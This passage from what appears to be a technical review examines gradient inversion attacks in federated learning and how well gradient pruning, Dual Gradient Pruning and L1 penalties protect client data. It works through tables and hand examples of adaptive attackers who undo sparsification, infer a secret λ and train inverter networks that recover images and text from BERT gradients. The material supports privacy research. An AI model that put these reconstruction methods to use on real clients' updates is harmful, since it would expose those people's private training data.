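The penalty was originally designed to protect against model theft, and a larger λ consistently did this better. With five layers on the server, the accuracy of the stolen copy fell from 90.2 to 87.5, 82.2 and 76.5 per cent as λ rose. The reconstruction results are only loosely relevant to a penalty on the update, because both the penalised quantity and the attacked message are different, but they do show that a defender cannot assume a larger λ is safer against reconstruction.

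### What pruning cost in 2021

Huang and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of accuracy and leakage for pruning, which sets the smallest entries of each gradient to zero. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaged its accuracy over five runs. They then attacked 50 images with the method of Geiping and colleagues, giving the attacker the labels and the private batch-normalisation statistics. In this table, a higher LPIPS means better protection, and "worst case" is the image the attacker recovered best.

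| Share pruned | Test accuracy | LPIPS for a single image, mean (worst case) | LPIPS in a batch of 32, mean (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.37% | 0.19 (0.02) | 0.45 (0.18) |
| 50% | 93.19% | 0.19 (0.02) | 0.46 (0.18) |
| 70% | 93.01% | 0.22 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.22) |
| 90% | 90.57% | 0.35 (0.14) | 0.52 (0.31) |
| 95% | 89.92% | 0.42 (0.22) | 0.54 (0.43) |
| 99% | 88.61% | 0.52 (0.32) | 0.58 (0.48) |
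| 99.9% | 83.58% | 0.52 (0.36) | 0.63 (0.54) |

Removing half the gradient entries barely reduces accuracy but gives almost no protection. Zhu and colleagues had suggested removing 70 per cent, which leaves a single image nearly as exposed as before, and Huang and colleagues could still recognise the reconstructions at 90 per cent. They concluded that a CIFAR-10 client may have to prune 99.9 per cent, losing around 10 points of accuracy. For MNIST digits on a small network, the figure was 99.99 per cent. Pruning also did not slow the attack, which took about a quarter of an hour on one graphics card with or without it.

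For a client that trains on single images, raising the pruning ratio from 99 to 99.9 per cent is not worthwhile, because it lowers accuracy by five points and leaves the mean LPIPS unchanged. The smaller drop in accuracy from 95 to 99 per cent may come partly from the training recipe, since Huang and colleagues cut the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.02 for the two heaviest settings.

"Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning" favoured combining 90 per cent pruning with InstaHide, which blends each private image with others and flips the signs of random pixels before training. In batches of 32 this raised the mean LPIPS to 0.73 and kept 86.1 per cent accuracy, both better than with 99.9 per cent pruning. The paper concluded that the best attacks "can currently be defended against with minor data utility loss", although a loss of seven points is not very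 minor. The conclusion looks better for a weaker attacker without the batch-normalisation statistics, whom InstaHide alone seemed to stop with a loss of about three points. It also depends on an attack from 2020 that compares the gradient of its guess with the pruned gradient without pruning both.

The accuracy lost to a given amount of pruning varies a lot between experiments. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* reports that 90 per cent pruning lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 (91.2 to 89.7 per cent) and 5.1 points on chest X-rays (91.2 to 86.1). *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025) studies federated unlearning, where the server has to remove the influence of some clients' data from a trained model. There, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.3 per cent with half the entries pruned and 62.2 per cent with 80 per cent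 pruned. The paper recommends pruning 60 per cent, which gives accuracy six points lower than pruning half.

### Why sparse updates slow training or send it the wrong way

*A Unified Control Framework* treats every such defence as a function that turns the true gradient into an altered one, g′, and asks when training on g′ still works. Let L(w) be the average loss at weights w, ∇L its gradient, and E an average over any randomness in the defence. The paper borrows three conditions from optimisation theory:

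1. ∇L · E[g′] ≥ μ‖∇L‖², with μ above zero. On average, the altered gradient must still point downhill.
2. ‖E[g′]‖ ≤ μ_G‖∇L‖. It must not be too long.
3. Var(g′) ≤ M + M_V‖∇L‖². Its random variation must be limited, and M is the part that remains even when the true gradient is tiny.

Suppose the loss is also bowl-shaped (strongly convex), with curvature between c and l, and the learning rate η is at most μ/(l(M_V + μ_G²)). If L* is the lowest possible loss, then after k steps

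E[L(wₖ) − L*] ≤ G + (1 − ηcμ)ᵏ · (L(w₀) − L* − G), where G = ηlM/(2cμ)

Training never closes the gap G. Noise of a fixed size makes M positive, which leaves a gap. Pruning involves no randomness, so M is zero and the gap disappears. The rest of the bound is multiplied by 1 − ηcμ at each step, so a smaller μ means slower training.

For top-k pruning, μ is at least the share of entries kept. The proof labels this number the pruning rate, but the inequality holds only for the share kept. Because pruning keeps the largest entries, keeping a tenth of the entries preserves at least a tenth of the gradient's squared length. If ηc is 0.01, training with an intact gradient halves the remaining loss in about 70 steps, and training with μ = 0.1 takes about 700. In *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning*, Beznosikov, Horváth and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result for a single worker,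 where the number of steps grows in proportion to how heavily the worker compresses.

That is the worst case, in which all entries are equally large. The framework's privacy analysis instead assumes that the entries follow a normal distribution, which also helps to explain the pattern in Huang and colleagues' results. Under this assumption, pruning the smallest half of the entries keeps 93 per cent of the squared length, pruning 90 per cent keeps 44 per cent, and pruning 99.9 per cent keeps 1.3 per cent. Removing the smallest half barely reduces accuracy because those entries hold so little of the gradient. For the same reason, it guarantees only a very small reconstruction error, and the paper concludes that pruning meets the framework's convergence condition but not its safety condition.

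The convergence result applies to one gradient computed on all the data. In federated learning, each client prunes its own gradient before the server averages the results, and even the first condition can then fail. *A Better Alternative to Error Feedback for Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning* (2020) works through an example from Beznosikov and colleagues. Three clients train a model with three weights. The best value of every weight is 0, and all three weights currently equal 1.

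| Gradient | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | −5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Client 2 | 4.5 | −5.5 | 4.5 |
| Client 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −5.5 |
| Average of the full gradients | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Average if each client sends only its largest entry | −1.83 | −1.83 | −1.83 |

For every weight, the two clients with a positive gradient entry drop that entry, so only the third client's negative entry reaches the server. The server subtracts the average from the weights, so the pruned average raises every weight, whereas the full average would lower them towards 0. The gradients grow along with the weights, so the weights grow by a factor of 1 + 11η/6 every round, without limit.

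An L1 penalty on the update, applied as soft thresholding with a fixed λ, has a milder effect here. The weights stop at λ/3.5, where the shrunken entries from the three clients cancel. With λ = 0.35, the gradients there are −0.55, 0.45 and 0.45, which shrink to −0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, so every weight stays at 0.1 instead of reaching 0. The error is bounded but permanent, and it grows with λ.

With a fixed λ, even a single client stops training short of the best model, because it sends nothing once every entry of its gradient is smaller than λ. Top-k pruning always sends k entries. Since gradients shrink during training, a fixed λ does the most harm late in training. Lowering λ along with the gradients would avoid the early stop but would also make the penalty behave much like pruning a fixed share of entries.

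### Sending the removed values later

The standard repair is error feedback, which *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) analyses for compressed gradients in general. Each client keeps a running store, e, of whatever it has not sent. In round t it does three things:

- add the store to the new gradient: pₜ = gₜ + eₜ
- prune the sum and send the result, sₜ
- keep the remainder for next time: eₜ₊₁ = pₜ − sₜ

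In the three-client example, client 1 sends −5.5 in the first round and stores the two values of 4.5. If the learning rate is small, its next gradient is nearly the same, so adding the stored values brings each of those two entries to about 9, which is larger than 5.5. Client 1 now sends one of them, with the right sign. Beznosikov and colleagues proved that training with several workers converges under this scheme for smooth, strongly convex losses. Their bound is looser when the compression is heavier and when the clients' gradients still disagree at the best model.

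Error feedback may weaken the privacy protection. Over many rounds, the total a client has sent equals the sum of its gradients minus whatever is still in its store. A value pruned in one round therefore tends to reach the server later, mixed with newer gradients. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020), which combines compression with differential privacy, warns that client-side error feedback may increase leakage and uses it only on the server.

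### Removing the largest entries too

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Gradient Pruning*, argue that top-k pruning protects badly because it keeps the largest entries, which make up most of the gradient's norm, so the pruned gradient stays close to the original. In the last layer, these entries also reveal the label, because the error for the right class is equal in magnitude to the errors for all the wrong classes combined.

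Dual Gradient Pruning removes the gradient entries with the largest and smallest absolute values in each layer. By default, it removes the largest 5 per cent and the smallest 75 per cent, and uses error feedback to limit the loss of accuracy. On the neuron from the earlier examples, with entries −0.10, −0.45, −0.20 and a bias entry of −0.50, removing the largest and the smallest leaves only −0.45 and −0.20. The attacker can no longer divide by the bias gradient, but can still tell that one of the two remaining pixels is 2.25 times as bright as the other. This pruning moves the gradient by a Euclidean distance of 0.51, compared with 0.10 when only the smallest entry is removed.

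Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients whose data had the same distribution. The attack in the table is again the one by Geiping and colleagues, and every defence removes 80 per cent of the entries.

| Entries removed | Test accuracy | LPIPS (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.62% | 0.003 |
| Smallest 80% (top-k pruning) | 93.44% | 0.029 |
| Largest 5%, smallest 75% | 93.40% | 0.316 |
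| Largest 10%, smallest 70% | 93.21% | 0.351 |
| Largest 20%, smallest 60% | 92.82% | 0.383 |

Dual Gradient Pruning is much better than top-k pruning against this attack. Its LPIPS is ten times as high, with a loss of 0.04 points of accuracy. Xue and colleagues found that top-k pruning had to remove more than 95 per cent of the entries to protect as well, and that its accuracy was then lower.

The small loss of accuracy depends on error feedback. Without it, accuracy was poor and training sometimes failed to converge, though larger networks did better. The proof of convergence assumes that the removed part is always less than a fixed fraction of the whole gradient. This is harder to guarantee than it is for top-k pruning, because the method withholds the largest entries. If a weight's gradient stays large and keeps its sign, the stored value for that weight grows every round and the weight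 stays among the withheld 5 per cent. The server then receives no update for that weight until its gradient changes. In practice gradients vary from batch to batch, which probably explains why training works.

*A Unified Control Framework* reports a larger accuracy loss in its own runs. Dual Gradient Pruning lost 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, slightly more than ordinary 90 per cent pruning, and 2.0 points on chest X-rays, where ordinary pruning lost 5.1. By these figures, it still reduces accuracy less than many other ways of altering an update, and it may be especially worthwhile on data where accuracy drops sharply when top-k pruning removes the large share of the update that it has to.

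An L1 penalty cannot copy this method, because it always keeps the largest entries.

### How to read a trade-off curve

Each of these results is one point on a curve of the model's accuracy against the attacker's error, with a point for each setting of the defence. A setting is worth considering only if no other setting is better on both measures. In the split-learning results with five layers on the server, the weakest penalty gives better accuracy and better protection than both stronger ones, so a defender has no reason to use the stronger ones. Comparing two defences at one setting each is informative only if one is better on both measures, because otherwise the defence that looks worse might do better at a different setting.

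The choice of attack changes each point's vertical position but not its accuracy. *A Unified Control Framework* reports several attacks on the same defended CIFAR-10 models. The scores below are SSIM, where 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

| Attack | No defence | 90% pruning | Dual Gradient Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' squared distance (2019) | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Geiping and colleagues' cosine distance (2020) | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
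| DGGI, which uses a diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| CI-Net, which uses a generative network | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Test accuracy | 91.2% | 89.7% | 89.5% |

The defence lowers accuracy by about 1.6 points but gives very little protection against the last attack, which recovers most of the image from the pruned updates. A defender who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the protection was nearly complete. However, the older attacks scored less than 0.5 even on an undefended update (first column), so their failure on a pruned one is weak evidence of how much information is left in it.

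Older attacks can also do better once the attacker knows the defence. Luo and colleagues found that Geiping and colleagues' attack reached only 9.7 dB against Dual Gradient Pruning on MNIST, but 35.6 dB once the attacker pruned the guessed gradient in the same way. The accuracy losses reported in older papers are therefore still useful, but the protection reported with them is an upper limit. A fair curve needs the strongest available attack at every setting, tuned to that setting, along with that attack's score on an undefended update. It should also report the worst-case image, since Huang and colleagues' 99 per cent pruning gave a mean LPIPS of 0.52 for single images, but one scored 0.32.

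## What happens when the attacker knows the update was made sparse?

An attacker who ignores the defence treats the sparse update as the client's real gradient and looks for an image that would produce it. Most of the protection that researchers have reported for pruning is against this kind of attacker. An adaptive attacker looks for an image that would produce this update after the client made it sparse. For an L1 penalty and a single training step, one can work out the result by hand.

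### One neuron with an L1 penalty

Suppose a neuron reads four pixels with values 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and its error is 0.2. Each weight's gradient is the error times its pixel, which gives 0.18, 0.10, 0.02 and 0, and the bias gradient is the error itself, 0.20. The client uses an L1 penalty with λ = 0.05, which over one step amounts to soft thresholding. Apart from a factor of the learning rate, which the server knows, the client sends 0.13, 0.05, 0 and 0 for the weights and 0.15 for the bias.

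An attacker who divides by the bias entry as usual gets pixel values of 0.87, 0.33, 0 and 0. The brightest pixel is nearly right, the next is a third too dark and the third is lost. An attacker who knows λ first adds 0.05 back to each surviving entry. This restores the weight gradients of 0.18 and 0.10 and the bias gradient of 0.20, and dividing then gives the first two pixels exactly, as 0.9 and 0.5. The two entries that were set to zero had true gradients of at most 0.05, so the attacker also knows that their pixels are at most 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.

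The client could raise λ to hide more:

| λ | Weight entries sent | Bias entry sent | What an attacker who knows λ learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13, 0.05, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0.9 and 0.5 exactly; the others are at most 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.08, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.9 exactly; the others are at most 0.5 |
| 0.18 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.02 | every pixel is at most 0.9 |

Hiding both bright pixels requires a λ of 0.18, and at that setting none of the neuron's weights change. The same conflict arises with other numbers. A weight changes only if its gradient is larger than λ, and the attacker can then restore that gradient and divide it by the bias gradient to get the pixel. The bias entry is available whenever a weight changes, because the bias gradient equals the error, and no weight gradient in the neuron can exceed the error while pixels lie between 0 and 1. So when a client trains on a single image,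 the attacker can recover the pixel for every first-layer weight that changes.

A real layer leaks more to the attacker, because hundreds of neurons receive the same pixels but have different errors. At a neuron with an error of 0.8, the weight for the 0.1 pixel has a gradient of 0.08, which survives a λ of 0.05, so the attacker recovers that pixel too. The attacker's upper limit on the black pixel falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. If 0.8 is the largest error in the layer, the client needs a λ of 0.72 to hide the brightest pixel, and then no weight in the layer changes.

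Top-k pruning is even easier to undo, because the surviving entries are exact and the attacker has nothing to add back. Using a batch of images protects the client with or without the penalty. Once the attacker restores the surviving entries of the averaged gradient, they still have to separate the same mix of images as in an undefended update.

### Hiding λ from the attacker

All of this assumes that the attacker knows λ. The server probably does, because someone has to give the clients their training settings, and the server is the natural place for that. But even a client that picked its own λ in secret would not keep it secret for long. Suppose a second neuron reads the same four pixels with an error of 0.4. After soft thresholding at 0.05, the client sends 0.31 for its first weight and 0.35 for its bias. Both neurons must agree on the first pixel, so

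(0.13 + λ)/(0.15 + λ) = (0.31 + λ)/(0.35 + λ)

Multiplying this out cancels the λ² terms and leaves λ = 0.05 as the only solution. Any other pair of neurons gives a second estimate to check it against.

With a batch, the two neurons blend the images differently and the equation no longer holds. The attacker can then search for λ along with the images. Luo and colleagues did this for two defences that rely on a secret number, though neither makes the update sparse. One trains each client at a secret random learning rate. Against it, the attack of Zhu and colleagues reached 12.9 dB when it assumed the wrong rate and 31.2 dB when it adjusted the rate along with the image. The other defence rounds the gradient and hides the range of values it rounded over. Against that one, the attack of Geiping and colleagues rose from 4.3 to 45.7 dB once it searched for the range too. A λ that is the same for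 every entry should be no harder to find than a hidden range.

### Applying the defence to the guess

The division only works where the update includes a fully connected layer that reads the image. Gradient matching needs a more general version of the same idea, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, write as a change to the matching term. Let G(x) be the gradient that the model produces on image x, and T the defence, so that the client sends u = T(G(x)). The ordinary attack looks for the x′ that minimises

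Dist(G(x′), u) + α · R(x′)

and the adaptive attack minimises

Dist(T(G(x′)), u) + α · R(x′)

where R is the prior, as before. The only difference is that the attacker puts the gradient of the made-up image through the defence before comparing it with the update. But this changes which image the search is heading for. In the ordinary attack, the client's real image does not fit the update, since its gradient is G(x) and the update is something else. In the adaptive attack it fits perfectly.

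For the four-pixel neuron, the squared distance between the real image's gradient and the update is 0.0079. The wrong image, with pixels 0.87, 0.33, 0 and 0, has a distance of 0 if it produces an error of 0.15, so a better search would only lead the ordinary attacker more reliably to the wrong image. If the attacker soft-thresholds both images' gradients before comparing them with the update, the distance is 0 for the real image and 0.0075 for the wrong one. The distance is also 0 for every other image with 0.9 and 0.5 in the first two pixels and values up to 0.25 in the last two, so the attacker has to rely on the prior to choose among them.

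Pruning misleads an ordinary attacker in the same way. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, pruning 90 per cent of them keeps 44 per cent of the squared length, which puts the real image's gradient at a cosine distance of 1 − √0.44, or about 0.34, from the update. The attacker's search can then find a meaningless image whose gradient is closer to the update.

To apply the defence to its own dummy gradient, the attacker has to know the defence's settings. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate the share of entries that the client kept by counting the non-zero entries in each layer, and then prune the dummy gradient to the same share. *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites the same weakness to explain why sparse gradients do not always protect the client's data. The attacker can also copy the client's mask, so that the comparison covers the same entries throughout the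 search. A pruning rule reapplied at every step can instead drop an entry that the client kept, and that entry has no influence on the image while it is dropped. However, copying the mask makes no use of the fact that the missing entries were small.

Some defences are hard for an attacker to reproduce in the reconstruction search because the search needs slopes to follow. If the client sends only the sign of each entry, the search has no useful slope, since the sign function is flat except for a jump at zero. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) solves this by replacing the sign in the matching term with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve of roughly the same shape.

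The attacker needs no substitute for soft thresholding, because it can add λ back to the size of each surviving entry before the search begins and then compare only those entries. That turns an update with an L1 penalty into a pruned update with the same mask, so against an adaptive attacker the penalty should protect a single-step update only about as well as pruning does. This correction does not work with several local steps, because the penalty acts at every step and the server receives only the total. The attacker would instead have to include the penalty in the simulated local training, which no one appears to have tried.

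### Pruning against an adaptive attacker

The clearest test of an adaptive attack on pruning is the MNIST study by Luo and colleagues. Top-k pruning removed 90 per cent of the entries, and Dual Gradient Pruning removed its usual 80 per cent. An honest-but-curious server used the attack of Geiping and colleagues. In the adaptive version, the server inferred the pruning from the zeros in the update and applied the same pruning to the dummy gradient throughout the search.

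| Defence | PSNR, ordinary attack | PSNR, adaptive attack | LPIPS, ordinary attack | LPIPS, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k pruning, 90% | 12.9 dB | 36.1 dB | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Dual Gradient Pruning | 9.7 dB | 35.6 dB | 0.62 | 0.03 |

For top-k pruning, the 23 dB gain means the squared error was about 200 times smaller, although the attacker received the same update in both cases. Adaptive attacks also did better against the study's other three defences, CENSOR, Soteria and PRECODE, which do not simply prune the smallest entries.

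The MNIST table has no score for an undefended update, so it does not show how much the pruning still hindered the attacker. Luo and colleagues ran larger tests that include one. They attacked 128 samples from each dataset, one at a time, after a single local step in the first round of training, which is about as easy as conditions get for an attacker. They again used an adaptive attack against both kinds of pruning. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructions, so a higher number is safer for the client.

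| Data | No defence | Top-k pruning, 90% | Dual Gradient Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.0056 | 0.0136 | 0.0108 |
| EMNIST handwritten characters | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Motion-sensor readings | 0.195 | 0.293 | 0.225 |
| Spoken keywords | 0.098 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

So pruning still offers some protection against an adaptive attacker. On CIFAR-10 it lowers the PSNR from 23.9 to 19.3 dB, which makes the reconstructed images noticeably worse, though often still recognisable. On handwritten characters it lowers the PSNR by only about 1 dB, from 36.9 dB, which makes little difference.

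More surprisingly, Dual Gradient Pruning protects less than top-k pruning on three of the four datasets, although Xue and colleagues had found it far more protective when each method removed 80 per cent of the entries. In this test Dual Gradient Pruning keeps 20 per cent of the entries and top-k pruning only 10, so the table doesn't show which is better at equal sparsity. But the result fits the idea that removing the largest entries mostly misleads an attacker who doesn't account for the pruning. Once the attacker compares only the surviving entries, which entries survive, and how many, matters much more than how far pruning has moved the update.

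These tests leave out error feedback. The server does not know which unsent values the client has stored, so pruning the real image's gradient in the same way would no longer reproduce the update. The store is empty in the first round, so the attack by Luo and colleagues did not face this problem. An attacker in a later round would need to estimate the stored values from earlier updates, and it is hard to say how well that would work. Error feedback could therefore hinder the attack on any one round, even though it lets more of the gradient through over many rounds.

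An adaptive attacker can also choose when to attack. CENSOR replaces the gradient with an update at right angles to it, but in the setup Luo and colleagues tested, it does so only during the first five epochs, because running it throughout reduced accuracy by 8 to 18 points. When they waited until the defence had stopped, their attack's score rose from 8.2 to 16.4 dB. Against an L1 penalty with a fixed λ, it would make more sense to attack early, since the first updates are the densest.

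Luo and colleagues conclude that a defence should irreversibly change every entry of the update. Their method, SVDefense, keeps only the strongest components of a matrix decomposition of the update. An L1 penalty changes every entry, but it changes the ones it keeps by the same known amount, which the attacker can add back.

### Reading the mask from a pruned model

Clients can also prune the model's weights instead of the update, so that they train and send a smaller network. *PriPrune* (Chu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this protects their data. The server subtracts the previous weights from the pruned ones to get the update, which gives a false value wherever the client has just pruned a weight. If a weight of 0.03 becomes zero, the server calculates a change of −0.03, even if training would have moved that weight by only 0.0005. These false values can be much larger than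 the real ones and can badly mislead an ordinary attack.

Their attack, Sparse Gradient Inversion, removes them:

1. Build a mask with a 1 for every weight that arrived non-zero and a 0 for every weight that arrived as zero.
2. Subtract the previous weights from the new ones and multiply the result by the mask.
3. Run the usual search with the cosine distance on what remains, for 10,000 iterations.

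Chu and colleagues attacked two models: a small convolutional network trained on batches of 20 images from FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, and VGG-11 trained on single CIFAR-10 images. They tried six ways of choosing which weights to prune, including random choice. They scored reconstructions mainly by normalised mutual information, which measures how much information two images share, so a higher score means a bigger leak. The ordinary attack failed on randomly pruned models even when only 20 per cent of the weights were removed. On FEMNIST, Sparse Gradient Inversion outperformed the ordinary attack for all six methods at every pruning rate. The leak shrank as the pruning rate rose, but the server could still reconstruct local data at 90 per cent.

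The attack, as Chu and colleagues describe it, is probably weaker than it could be. It masks the received update but not the gradient of the dummy image, so the client's real data do not fit perfectly, whereas they do in the attack by Luo and colleagues.

The paper's own defence, PriPrune, prunes the weights a second time before the client sends them, targeting those with the largest gradients. Chu and colleagues had found that withholding these weights protected the data most but also reduced accuracy most. To limit the loss of accuracy, the client keeps its own values for the withheld weights, puts them into the next global model it receives and continues training.

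PriPrune also lets the client learn how much to withhold. Every weight j has a probability αⱼ of staying with the client, and the client adjusts the weights and the probabilities together to minimise a loss with three parts:

- the ordinary training loss
- a privacy loss, which is high when a weight with a large gradient has a small αⱼ
- a penalty on the sum of the probabilities, which discourages the client from withholding everything

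The last part is in effect an L1 penalty, since probabilities are never negative, but it is meant to keep the message from becoming too sparse. If we ignore the training loss, the other two parts balance when αⱼ is roughly proportional to the size of the weight's gradient.

On FEMNIST, Chu and colleagues report that PriPrune improved privacy by 36.3 per cent over PruneFL, one of the six pruning methods, with no loss of accuracy. Their attack accounts for the extra zeros because it reads the mask from the update it receives. A relative improvement does not show whether the reconstructions became unrecognisable, and it is unclear how much of the gain comes from sparsity. The client now trains from a model that differs from the global one in places the server cannot see, so the server computes its made-up gradients on the wrong model. Those hidden weights may protect the client more than the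 zeros do. Chu and colleagues did not include an attacker who tries to recover the hidden weights along with the images, which would be needed to test this.

### Guarantees based on distance

Several papers use theorems to argue that pruning or a similar defence limits what an attacker can recover. Most of these theorems are based on the distance between the true gradient and the update, which does not constrain an adaptive attacker.

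The theorem in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* is the clearest case. With l as the assumed limit on how fast the gradient changes with the image, its proof compares the real image x with a reconstruction x′:

l · ‖x − x′‖ ≥ ‖G(x) − G(x′)‖ = ‖G(x) − u‖

The inequality is just the assumption. The equality on the right holds only if G(x′) = u, meaning the reconstruction's gradient equals the update exactly as the client sent it. For such a reconstruction, a larger change to the gradient does force a larger error, as the theorem states. But the adaptive attacker looks for images with T(G(x′)) = u, and the equality generally fails for those. The real image is one of them, and its error is zero.

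In the four-pixel example, the update lies 0.089 from the true gradient. The ordinary attacker's image has an error of 0.197 over the four pixels, and the theorem correctly rules out a perfect reconstruction by that method. The adaptive attacker recovers the pixel values 0.9 and 0.5 exactly, and has an error of 0.1 if it sets the other two to zero. Using neurons with larger errors reduces the adaptive attacker's error further, while the update stays just as far from the true gradient at this neuron.

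The theorem also assumes that every possible update is the gradient of some image. This is false, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the gradient of a typical network has millions of entries, so the gradients of all possible images form only a thin surface within the space of possible updates. The theorem's other assumption, the limit of l, makes it impossible for them to fill the whole space. A pruned gradient will nearly always lie off that surface, in which case no image has exactly that gradient and the theorem does not apply.

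Xue and colleagues justify Dual Gradient Pruning with a similar bound, which they call "non-rigorous". They divide the distance between two gradients by the rate at which the gradient changes with the image, then substitute the pruned gradient for the reconstruction's gradient. As before, this substitution excludes an attacker who prunes the guess's gradient. In their supporting experiment, reconstructions got worse on all four measures as the gradient moved further away, but they used the attack by Geiping and colleagues without adapting it.

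The theorem for SVDefense has a different problem because it only puts an upper limit on the attacker's error. It assumes an attacker who can match a received gradient to within ε, and shows that with the defence in place the attacker's gradient lies within ε + √(1 − τ) · ‖g‖ of the true gradient g, where τ is the share of the gradient's squared length that the client keeps. An attacker with no error at all satisfies this limit, but Luo and colleagues read a higher limit as stronger protection. Their experiments are much better evidence for SVDefense than this theorem.

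PriPrune comes with a theorem of another kind, which limits the information that one round can reveal to any attacker, adaptive or not. It avoids the problem with distance, but it gives pruning almost no credit. With p for the share of weights pruned and B for the batch size, the limit is

1 + (1 − p)/(2 ln 2) + 2 log(1/B) + 2Δ + d* · log(2πe)

Here d* is the size of the largest set of gradient entries in which none is determined by the others, and Δ depends on how those entries vary together. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the limit by 0.58, while each of the d* entries adds about 4.1 (using base-2 logarithms). Pruning most of the model therefore lowers the limit by about a seventh of what one such entry adds, unless it also makes d* much smaller.

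A useful guarantee for pruning would have to describe the whole set of images that lead to the same update, since the attacker can't use the update to tell them apart. In the four-pixel example, that set contains every image with 0.9 and 0.5 in the first two pixels and values up to 0.25 in the other two. The client's protection depends on how large and varied this set is.

Random noise makes the problem easier to analyse, because an attacker who knows the rule still doesn't know the numbers the client drew. Luo and colleagues considered an attacker who also adds noise to the made-up gradient and averages over n draws. If the client's noise has variance σ², the mismatch between the true gradient and the attacker's has variance (n + 1)/n · σ², which is more than if the attacker had added no noise. Pruning and soft thresholding involve no random draws, so an attacker who knows the rule can repeat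 them exactly. For this reason, *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (2024) adds a little noise to the surviving entries when it analyses pruning. As that noise shrinks to zero, the method becomes ordinary pruning and the attacker's uncertainty about the surviving entries disappears.

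## What do attackers with learned models recover from sparse updates?

An adaptive attacker who receives a sparse update can often narrow the client's image down to a set of candidates that would all have produced it. The smoothness prior used in most of the attacks so far helps little in choosing among them. A neural network trained on many photographs or sentences is a much better guide to which candidate is likely. Some attackers train a network to turn updates directly into data, while others search only among the images that an image generator can produce. Nobody appears to have tried either approach on updates made with an L1 penalty, so the evidence on sparsity comes from pruning.

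### Training a network to undo the defence

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, replace the search with ordinary supervised learning. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server that knows the model and the defence, and has some public data similar to the clients' data. It proceeds as follows:

1. Run a public image through the current global model and compute its gradient, as a client would.
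2. Apply the client's defence to that gradient.
3. Repeat for the whole public collection, keeping each image together with its defended gradient.
4. Train a network, the inverter, to predict the image from the defended gradient with the smallest mean squared error.
5. Feed the inverter the update that a real client sends.

For a batch, the inverter outputs several images at once. The gradient doesn't depend on their order, so the training error is computed using the ordering of the outputs that fits best. The inverter is a plain three-layer network. Gradients of larger models have too many entries to feed into it, so Wu and colleagues randomly assign each entry to one of a smaller number of bins and sum each bin. Training an inverter for images took about an hour and a half on one graphics card.

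An attacker who trains an inverter has to run the defence but does not have to differentiate it. Gradient matching needs a smooth approximation of a defence that keeps only the signs, but an inverter can learn from the signs directly. An L1 penalty should also be easy to handle this way when a client takes several local steps and the attacker can no longer simply add λ back. The attacker would simulate the penalised training on public images and record the resulting updates. Each training example would require a full round of simulated local training, which may be slow for a large model.

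Wu and colleagues trained their inverter on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and attacked 1,000 test images. They compared it with the attack of Geiping and colleagues and with a 2021 attack by Jeon and others that uses an image generator as its prior. They adapted both of these attacks to the defences. Against pruning, the adapted attacks compared gradients only at the surviving entries. The table gives the PSNR for updates computed from one image.

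| Model | Attack | No defence | Signs only | 99% pruning | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (15,000 weights) | Geiping and colleagues | 22.3 dB | 10.0 dB | 8.8 dB | 8.3 dB |
| | Generator prior | 33.4 dB | 13.6 dB | 14.4 dB | 9.4 dB |
| | Trained inverter | 24.8 dB | 19.0 dB | 15.9 dB | 20.2 dB |
| ResNet-20 (270,000 weights) | Geiping and colleagues | 9.3 dB | 8.4 dB | 7.7 dB | 8.9 dB |
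| | Generator prior | 12.6 dB | 10.4 dB | 6.3 dB | 6.5 dB |
| | Trained inverter | 18.0 dB | 19.4 dB | 17.0 dB | 17.4 dB |

The inverter is the best attack in every defended case, but pruning weakens it more than the other two defences do. On LeNet, 99 per cent pruning leaves about 150 numbers from which to reconstruct an image with 3,072 pixel values. The inverter's PSNR of 15.9 dB corresponds to a typical pixel error of 16 per cent of the range, compared with 25 per cent for a flat image in the average colour. The attacker recovers rough colours and layout but little detail. The generator attack is close behind in this case, with the same LPIPS of 0.47.

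The inverter does much better on text, where the models are larger. Wu and colleagues attacked a BERT text classifier and a small language model. They froze the layer that turns words into vectors, because its gradient would reveal the words immediately. The baseline is TAG, a gradient-matching attack for text. The table gives the percentage of tokens (words or pieces of words) that each attack put in the right place.

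| Model | Attack | No defence | Signs only | 99% pruning | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | TAG | 8.4 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| | Trained inverter | 61.9 | 63.9 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| | Inverter trained on random words | 52.0 | 50.8 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Small language model | TAG | 74.1 | 100.0 | 34.3 | 64.3 |
| | Trained inverter | 89.6 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 82.5 |
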